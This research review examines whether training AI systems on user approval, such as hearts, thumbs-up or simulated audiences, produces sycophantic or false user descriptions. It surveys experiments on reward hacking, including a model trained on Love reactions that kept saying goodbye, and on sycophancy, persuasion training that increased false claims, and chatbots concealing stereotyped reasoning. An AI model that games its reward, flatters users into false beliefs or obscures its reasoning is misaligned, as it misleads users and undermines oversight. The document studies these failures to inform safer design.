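*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used approval from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can hold down on a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. A ten-point rise in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

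Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They used its predictions as a "Love reward" to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on the Love reward. Han and colleagues tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users and also scored it offline.

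| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

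People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation with the version trained with the highest weight on the Love reward, a user kept typing gibberish and the model kept wishing them a fantastic day. Both versions trained on this reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the version with the highest weight, because they saw no repeated goodbyes in the other one. But even at the lower weight of 0.1, the share of replies containing "bye" almost tripled, which no one would have noticed by reading conversations.

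Han and colleagues' measurements don't fully support the claim in their introduction that the model maintained helpfulness and safety while Love reactions rose by up to 28%. Helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. It is hard to tell how much a user would notice the drop in helpfulness, because the score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero.

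The Love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. Han and colleagues therefore considered it useful mainly for tone and recommended using it with separate checks on factuality. They did not report whether the trained versions made more factual errors. In their review of the training data, they found that correct answers do earn hearts, but the reward model evidently detected warmth more easily.

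Training on this reward would put little pressure on a summarizer to learn about Dana. The line "enjoys warm, upbeat replies" would probably raise the score of almost any user's description, and "likes to wrap conversations up quickly" might too. Both would work as instructions to the generator, whether or not they were true of the user. The reward could still favour some personal detail, since the reward model reads up to ten turns of the conversation, but that model learned from what users in general tend to love.

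Han and colleagues propose rewarding Love only when the reply also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. When the scores are added, a high enough Love score can make up for a less helpful answer. They had not yet tested their proposal.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

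OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an existing mixture that included rewards for correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

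Besides the ratings, the update included new ways of using memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the model with and without the rating signal. The incident is good evidence that a model trained partly on approval can become sycophantic without its developer noticing, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

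OpenAI wrote that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but gave no examples or figures. It had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Even an accurate memory could worsen the effects, for example if it recorded opinions that the user would like to hear again. Neither account describes using users' ratings to train the system that writes memories, so the incident doesn't show that approval made ChatGPT's descriptions of its users less accurate.

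Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results. The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just rewarded. A summarizer trained on user approval could pass the same kind of test even if its descriptions had become less accurate.

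Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to human testers' judgement. In its first account, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. That would help with Dana's investment that goes wrong a year later, if she connects the loss with the advice and reports it to OpenAI.

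### How much flattery people reward

Several later studies tested whether people approve of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which people trusted a sycophantic model more than the alternative and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split.

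People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say they did so because it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to cite the most useful advice as their reason. A developer who asked Dana "Does this assistant understand you?" and rewarded the summarizer for a yes might therefore be rewarding flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. Participants talked with chatbots that had either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more sycophantic, and if anything, they liked the more sycophantic version less. They also found the newer GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable than GPT-4o. The paper cautions that people may still like the sycophancy that ordinary chatbots already have, and suggests that companies may have adjusted their models to the level users prefer.

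The three studies are compatible if people like flattery until they notice it. An approval reward would then stop favouring cruder flattery without intervention, but keep favouring subtle flattery. A compliment in a stored description may be especially hard to notice, since Dana reads the answer and might never open the description it was based on.

Ratings from everyday use support this concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these types got a thumbs-up more often than average.

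This is a correlation, and people who come for reassurance may give high ratings whatever response they get. Sharma and colleagues also identified about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and often acted on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so a later rating would not have corrected the reward in those conversations.

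### Texts written to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the closest experiment in which researchers trained models to write descriptions for approval and then checked whether the descriptions were true. El and Zou gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, from which the models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas that compared two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred.

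GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The table gives the share of texts in which it found them:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six comparisons, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where false claims became less common. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 57% more misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, but that amounts to about five more pitches with misrepresentation in every thousand.

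The audience also probably wasn't always rewarding the falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful, yet they won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's pitches. Llama's won 56.3% with hardly any increase in misrepresentation, so its gain came mostly from something other than false claims, perhaps better writing. In a separate test, El and Zou showed people pitches from a version of Llama that had also learned to predict the audience's comments. People preferred these to the untrained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices.

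A summarizer's situation differs in two ways. El and Zou's audience read the text itself, whereas Dana usually rates an answer that draws on the description of her, which weakens the link between a false claim and the reward. But Dana may well enjoy an answer that treats her as a gifted writer, while a buyer has no personal reason to want to hear that a pair of headphones is excellent. The experiment makes it plausible that rewarding approval would make descriptions somewhat less true, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

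### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a summarizer on user approval alone and then measured whether its descriptions were true. This is the most important gap in the evidence on flattering descriptions because it leaves the theory's central prediction untested.

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) came closest to training a model to describe users with user approval as the reward. At each turn of a conversation, its 3-billion-parameter model wrote a profile of the user and then a reply. The users were simulated, so their true profiles were known. One reward was based on how well the model's profile matched the true one on items such as age, occupation and interests. The other came from GPT-4o-mini, which played the user and judged whether the user would want to continue talking. It was instructed to look for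 a natural, relevant and interesting reply and to treat shallow praise as a fault.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on each reward separately. They then had GPT-4o, which could see the user's true persona, judge how well the replies suited the user:

| Reward used in training | After the user's first message | Average over ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Wish to continue talking only | 58.9 | 66.2 |
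| Accuracy of the profile only | 41.9 | 45.5 |

The middle row is almost the missing experiment, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how accurate that model's profiles were. Accuracy can't be inferred from the quality of the replies. The user's first message was always "Hello", so a score of 58.9 at that point cannot reflect any knowledge of the user. The model had mostly learned to chat in a way that suits people in general. Zhao and colleagues did measure profile accuracy in a 70-turn conversation for the model trained on both rewards, so they could have measured it for this model too.

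The approval reward in this system also has a loophole. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o-mini judged each reply against the profile that the model had inferred, not the true one. A model could therefore earn the full reward by inventing a user who is easy to please and writing a reply for that user. The conversation limits this, since a profile that contradicts what the user has written would make the reply look odd, but early on the user has written almost nothing that a profile could contradict.

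Other trained profile writers have different rewards. *RecLM*, a recommendation system from 2024, uses a reward model that scores the profile itself from a human perspective, not the user's reaction to an answer based on it. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) trains a profile writer to help predict which arguments will persuade someone, and includes a prompt for a profile "optimized for changing the author's view". This is close to a request for a manipulative description, but the training is for predicting persuasion, not pleasing the user. *Not Yet in the Profile* (November 2026) rewards profiles for helping to predict ratings and tags and to answer questions.

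Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. Researchers could give simulated users known profiles, as Zhao and colleagues did, and have them rate answers from a frozen generator. The researchers would train only the summarizer on these ratings and check every claim in its descriptions against the true profile before, during and after training. Training a second summarizer to predict the same users' choices would separate the effect of approval from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Giving some users another person's description would show whether the ratings depended on describing the right person.

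Choosing the simulated users would be the hardest part. Instructing them to enjoy flattery largely determines the result, while instructing them to dislike shallow praise, as Zhao and colleagues did, biases it against flattery. Ratings from real people would avoid this problem, but their true profiles are harder to establish, and the experiment would expose them to the flattery or manipulation that researchers were trying to detect.

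## How preference data, automated judges and user profiles feed sycophancy

An approval reward can favour flattering descriptions only if human or automated raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and if the description can make the generator agree more. Researchers have measured these two conditions separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) covers both in three studies from Meta, which examine human preference data, automated judges and user profiles.

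### Separating warranted from inappropriate agreement

Agreement is not sycophantic when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement. Their grader, an LLM judge, works in three steps:

1. It labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. An unverifiable claim concerns something an outsider cannot check, such as whether the user's boss shouted at them today.
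2. It classifies how the answer treats the claim and gives it an agreeability score. A strong challenge scores 0. Soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation come next, and explicit validation scores 6.
3. Fixed rules combine the two labels. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

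In one example, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings using several accounts. Sympathy for the family is appropriate, but an answer that also calls the plan "just sharing what happened" is sycophantic because it endorses fake reviews.

Three members of the team labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the humans found none. Overall, the grader flagged 52% of the answers and the humans flagged 44%. The rates below are therefore probably somewhat too high, though comparisons between conditions should be less affected.

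### What raters preferred

If people prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for it in three datasets of people choosing between answers. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people comparing two models' answers on a public website. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. For Community Alignment, which three members of the Meta team helped create, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

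The grader scored about 42,000 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
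| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement by a modest margin, and in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment the preference was stronger when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation of sycophancy, that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The margin was also positive in every dataset when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the grader.

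The Chatbot Arena data fits this conclusion badly. Its gap was largest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Its votes also most resemble an approval reward, because real users chose the answers they liked.

The gap for inappropriate agreement alone was smaller, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But in most pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment, compared with 59%, 59% and 52% for agreeability in general. So raters in the first two datasets favoured inappropriate agreement almost as strongly as agreement of any kind.

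Chatbot Arena voters also disliked wrongful correction. When only one of two answers strongly challenged a valid claim, they preferred the other 74% of the time. This preference is reasonable, but a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones could learn from it to penalize correction in general.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that human ratings favour sycophancy. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize it, the paper found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and its regression on HH-RLHF showed that people tended to prefer answers matching their beliefs. The paper also found that optimizing Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy. The Meta results, on the same dataset, agree in direction with that regression. They also suggest that much of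 the preference may be harmless, since an answer should match a user's belief when the belief is true.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. Its test, ELEPHANT, measures how far an answer protects the user's self-image through five behaviours: comforting without criticism, approving of wrongdoing, hedging, suggesting ways to cope instead of ways to change the situation, and accepting doubtful assumptions. Models comforted users in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%.

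Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more comfort and hedging, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to avoid suggesting action. People seem to have rewarded a gentle tone more than a failure to disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the 2026 version of the paper found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, again with small differences.

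Taken together, these results count against a strong, general taste for flattery among raters. They don't show that ratings are safe to train on, because optimization can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a reward model has learned only that raters choose the wrongly agreeing answer 55% of the time. On the scale that such models normally use, the reward difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of wrongful agreement by

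e^(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4.

A model that agreed wrongly in half of such cases would end up doing so in 88%. Real answers differ in many other ways, which could shrink or enlarge the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preferences but did not train a model on them, so it is still unknown how much of the gap would remain after training.

### What agreement does to the people who like it

People may prefer agreement even when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it, yet they rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality.

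In an exploratory analysis in the same study's preprint, sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may explain part of the effect, since someone who reads only about their own feelings has less reason to apologize. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how many conflicts went unrepaired.

Sycophancy is also common. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

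Sycophancy is a problem for an approval reward because it would raise the user's rating at the end of the conversation, while some of the harm would fall on someone who never gives a rating. If Dana asks whether she was wrong to cancel a visit to her brother, her thumbs-up doesn't show how he took it.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge. The judge needs a rubric, a written statement of what makes an answer good. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics about kindness and service can reward sycophancy without mentioning it.

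The researchers began with 3,602 values from a catalogue of what AI models express in real conversations. They used a language model to estimate which values would make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then checked its estimates with a second test on 20 sample conversations. They then chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness, customer focus and social harmony.

Claude Opus wrote a rubric stressing each value, and each value also had an opposite rubric. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The opposite rubric rewards answers that correct factual errors even when this causes friction.

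The researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric. They then tested all the versions on messages containing doubtful claims, using a grader that did not see the rubrics.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Stresses one of the 20 values | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

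The difference between the top and bottom rows is 2.95 points. About two-thirds of it comes from the increase over the neutral rubric and the rest from the opposite rubrics, which explicitly reward correction. The difference had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference was 1.07 points after 250 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

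These numbers don't measure how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to cause it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, stressing "clinical precision" or "realistic expectations" reduced inappropriate agreement, while stressing "self-expression" or "context-awareness" increased it. The experiment also used only one small model, and they note that larger models or a KL penalty might weaken the effect.

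The result for context-awareness is the most relevant to personalization. Under that rubric, the judge rewards answers that fit "the user's evident worldview and circumstances", which is close to what a developer would ask of a judge grading personalized answers. Under a rubric for respect for expertise, one of the 20 selected values, the judge rewards deference to the user's claims about their own field. This resembles POPI's instruction "Acknowledge user expertise". If a judge with such a rubric supplied the approval reward, a summarizer could earn it by describing more users as experts.

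### A profile in front of the question

The setup in the third Meta study is the closest to a generator reading a description. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph user profile before a question and measured whether this made 14 models agree more.

The users were 953 invented people with detailed biographies. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 3,298 messages in their voices, each making a doubtful claim and putting some pressure on the assistant to accept it. In one, a high-school student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about student housing and mental health. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether the approach is on the right track. Each model answered the same messages after reading different material:

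| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| The profile of a very different person | +0.3 |
| A long conversation about maths and science | −1.5 |
| A long conversation with the same user | +1.7 |
| A long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the maths and science conversation | +2.4 |
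| The user's profile, then the conversation with that user | +3.5 |

The matching profile raised the average rate by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The small rise with another person's profile could be due to chance. Length alone doesn't explain the effect of the conversations, since 32,000 tokens of maths and science slightly reduced agreement. The pattern fits OpenAI's remark, made about the GPT-4o incident, that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse.

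Every model agreed more after reading the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The agreement rate rose from 28% to 46% for GPT-4o and from 24% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while it stayed below 1% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

The test favours large effects because the messages drew on the same biographies as the profiles, which made a matching profile relevant to nearly every claim. In everyday use, a stored description of Dana would be relevant to only some questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their figures probably overstate the effect in real conversations, where signals about the user are sparser.

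The models could detect whether a profile fitted the message, but they could not check who was writing. The contrast between the two profiles therefore does not show that only accurate descriptions increase agreement. A false profile written to fit the message would presumably have worked as well, though the study did not include one. For example, if Dana asks about shares, the false description "Dana is an experienced investor" fits her question better than a true one about her gluten-free recipes.

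The effect didn't depend mainly on profiles that openly asked for agreement. Two LLM judges rated how strongly each profile suggested that the person wanted others to agree with them. The profile's effect on the odds of inappropriate agreement was only about 7% larger for each standard deviation increase in this rating. The researchers treat this result as descriptive, not causal. Still, a filter that removed only phrases such as "dislikes being contradicted" would probably leave most of the effect.

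### Conflicting results from other tests

Other researchers have found much larger effects. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real histories from 38 students, each covering about two weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A model condensed each history into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten situations adapted from a Reddit forum. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

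| | No context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The ten situations had no particular connection to the students, so the profiles increased agreement even though they didn't fit the question. In the Meta study, a profile that didn't fit had almost no effect. The models' instructions may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues presented the memory with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer, and they suspect that this prompt mattered more than the information about the user. They did not test the prompt with another student's profile, which would have separated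 the effect of the prompt from the effect of the information.

The studies also found different effects from unrelated conversations. Meta's maths and science text reduced agreement slightly, while Jain and colleagues' random conversations about facts and writing increased sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama result is weak because the model produced gibberish with more than half of these conversations, which the researchers had to exclude. For the other two models, some of the apparent effect of a user's history may come from having any history at all, regardless of its content.

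In a separate test by Jain and colleagues, accuracy did matter. The students rated how closely models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving a model access to a student's conversations made no difference on average. But the better a model had inferred the student's politics, the more its explanations matched them, by up to about half a point on a four-point scale. If Dana likes answers that reflect her politics, an approval reward would therefore favour describing her politics correctly.

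Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found the largest effects. They gave 13 models a profile listing ten attributes, including age, health and preferences, and an LLM judge scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to 1. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in each profile but kept the question the same, 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

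In the Meta study, the same Claude model barely moved, from 0.3% inappropriate agreement to 1.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in three of the studies and shows how far the results depend on the test:

| Study | What it measured | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Inappropriate agreement with doubtful claims | 48% | 50% |
| Jain and colleagues | No hint that the user was wrong | 30% | about 75% |
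| Wang and colleagues | Resistance to sycophancy, out of 100 | 55 | 1 |

A difference in definition probably explains much of this. The judge used by Wang and colleagues compared each answer with a general one and penalized any drift towards the user's preferences. An assistant that recommends the kind of job Dana said she wanted has drifted in this sense, but may not have endorsed anything false. The Meta grader would not flag that answer, only a failure to correct her. Six annotators accepted about 85% of the verdicts from Wang and colleagues' judge, but they were checking how it applied its own definition.

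Researchers also disagree about whether a condensed description does more harm than the records behind it. In three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, memory profiles had a far larger effect than full conversations. Wang and colleagues likewise found that profiles reduced resistance by an average of 2.08 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.56 for passages retrieved from past conversations.

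*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) did not find that more elaborate memory systems increase sycophancy more than simple retrieval does. It tested six models with four memory systems on questions about 20 users, measuring sycophancy, irrelevant personal references and repetition. Any form of memory lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The more elaborate systems, which summarize memories or build a picture of the user, generally did worse overall than simple retrieval of old text. But on false factual claims alone, the two approaches had similar effects. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell from 81 out of 100 to 39 with simple retrieval and to between 38 and 44 with the elaborate systems. The two approaches also scored close to each other with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

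One reason may be that the memory systems in OP-Bench retrieved entries even when they were irrelevant to the question, whereas Wang and colleagues used a routing step that could skip retrieval. Another may be that neither Jain and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared a summary with a history that contained the same facts, in the same position and with the same instructions. Their results therefore don't show that condensing a history is itself the problem.

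OP-Bench also contains questions about events that never happened, to test whether the assistant pretends to remember them. Adding memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 68 to between 22 and 27, though memory should have helped. A model without memory can easily reply that it has no record of the event, but a false event may seem plausible to a model that has a few true facts about Dana in view.

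### The description as a lever on agreement

The four studies found effects of different sizes, but all found that information about a user can change how readily a model sides with that user. A summarizer controls some of that information. In the earlier investing examples, it gained approval by misstating Dana's experience or by truthfully mentioning that she likes praise. The four studies suggest that even an ordinary fact about her could have a similar effect.

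Suppose Dana asks whether she was wrong to cancel a visit to her brother. If the generator is given the description "Dana works nights as a nurse and often cooks for her family", it may reassure her that she already does a great deal, whereas without a description it may suggest that she apologize. If she prefers the reassurance, a reward based on her approval makes the model that describes users more likely to write such descriptions.

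The incentive may be weak at first. Suppose that siding with Dana raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 10 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. A profile that raised agreement by 7 points, the average effect in the Meta study, would then raise approval by only 0.7 points. With approval near 50%, a trainer would need about 40,000 rated answers with the profile and 40,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

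But nobody had trained those profiles to produce agreement. A summarizer trained on approval would try many wordings and keep the ones that worked, and the reversed preferences in Wang and colleagues' test show that changing one statement can reverse an answer. If a wording raised agreement by 50 points, approval would rise by 5 points, and about 800 rated answers of each kind would be enough to detect that rise. Habits that work for many users would be the easiest to learn, because those users' ratings add up across the whole training set.

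A sycophantic description raises approval only when the user likes agreement. In Chatbot Arena, when someone made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. If Dana really wants blunt comments on her stories, the summarizer would get more approval by saying so. The sycophantic description gets more approval from users who signal that the matter is settled. In Chatbot Arena, these users preferred agreement by 18.8 points on contested claims and 21.8 points on valid ones.

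How much a summarizer can gain also depends on the generator. Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately in so few of the Meta tests, with or without a profile, that a summarizer would have had almost nothing to gain on those questions. It would have had a lot to gain with GPT-4o Mini. A description stored for months also influences answers less than the profiles in the Meta study did, since it can't match every question and may be far from the latest one.

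Developers can reduce a profile's effect on sycophancy without retraining the model that writes the profile or the one that uses it. Wang and colleagues prompted models to first consider whether they needed the profile and memories to answer the question. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy from 20 to 48 out of 100, but the model had scored 99.5 without any information about the user. The prompt worked much better against irrelevant personal references, such as mentions of a user's job, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91.

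## Audits of stereotyped descriptions

A model told that Dana is a nurse may guess things Dana never mentioned, such as gender, income or taste in films. Researchers have audited such guesses in models' answers, in models' internal calculations and in the memories assistants keep. Almost none of the audited models were trained to describe users for a downstream reward, so the results mostly show which stereotypes a summarizer would bring to that training.

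### Wrong guesses, lucky guesses and exaggerated traits

Suppose a model knows Dana's job and little else. An audit could confuse three different errors:

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess from a group | "Dana prefers savings accounts", when she prefers shares | Compare the description with Dana |
| Lucky guess from a group | "Dana is a woman", when nothing in her history shows it | Compare the description with her history |
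| True trait with too much weight | Dana asks for a novel and gets only novels about hospitals | Compare answers written with and without the trait |

Auditors who compare the description with the facts about Dana will miss the lucky guess, because it is true. If they compare it with her history instead, they will flag both guesses but won't know which one is true. They will miss the exaggerated trait either way, because Dana is a nurse and her history shows it.

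### Caricatures of simulated people

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), an earlier paper on simulated people, provides a way to measure exaggerated traits. It studies models that answer questions in the role of a given kind of person, which some social scientists use in place of survey respondents. It defines a caricature as an answer that is recognizably different from a default person's answer and exaggerates the group's features at the expense of the topic.

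To test for a recognizable difference, they trained a classifier to separate the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". To measure exaggeration, they built a scale from words typical of the persona at one end and words typical of the topic at the other:

exaggeration = (s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only)).

Here s measures how close a set of answers is to the persona end. An exaggeration score of 0 means the answers resemble anyone's answers on the topic, and a score of 1 means they resemble the persona's answers when no topic is given. As an example with invented numbers, if s is 0.1 for the topic alone, 0.5 for the persona alone and 0.4 for the answers being scored, exaggeration is 0.75.

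GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played members of political groups or marginalized racial and ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. When playing a nonbinary person discussing computers and electronics, it wrote mainly about identity. The researchers had assigned the persona, so the exaggeration did not come from a wrong guess about the group. A generator that reads "Dana is a nurse" could exaggerate in the same way. However, the caricature score does not compare the output with a real person, and some nurses may want novels about hospitals.

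### Guesses from hobbies, food and dialect

Other audits test what models infer when the user doesn't name a group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each simulated user wrote an introduction, with or without a stated age, gender, race or social class, then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six turns. These topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup or beer.

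The researchers tested three small open models by asking them questions and by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They had trained the probe on introductions that either stated a group or gave no information.

When users had stereotypically Asian interests but did not state their race, the probe read "Asian" from Google's Gemma 2 in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the interests were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked directly about their own age, gender, race or class, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The guess still showed in other responses. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

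Most conversations contain far fewer than six stereotypical clues in a row, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often models make such guesses in practice. They also measure unsupported guesses rather than wrong ones, since a simulated user who never states a race doesn't have one.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both to users who stated their identity and to users who only hinted at it. When asked about the recommendations, the chatbots obscured how identity had influenced them. Dana therefore can't find out what an assistant has assumed about her just by asking it.

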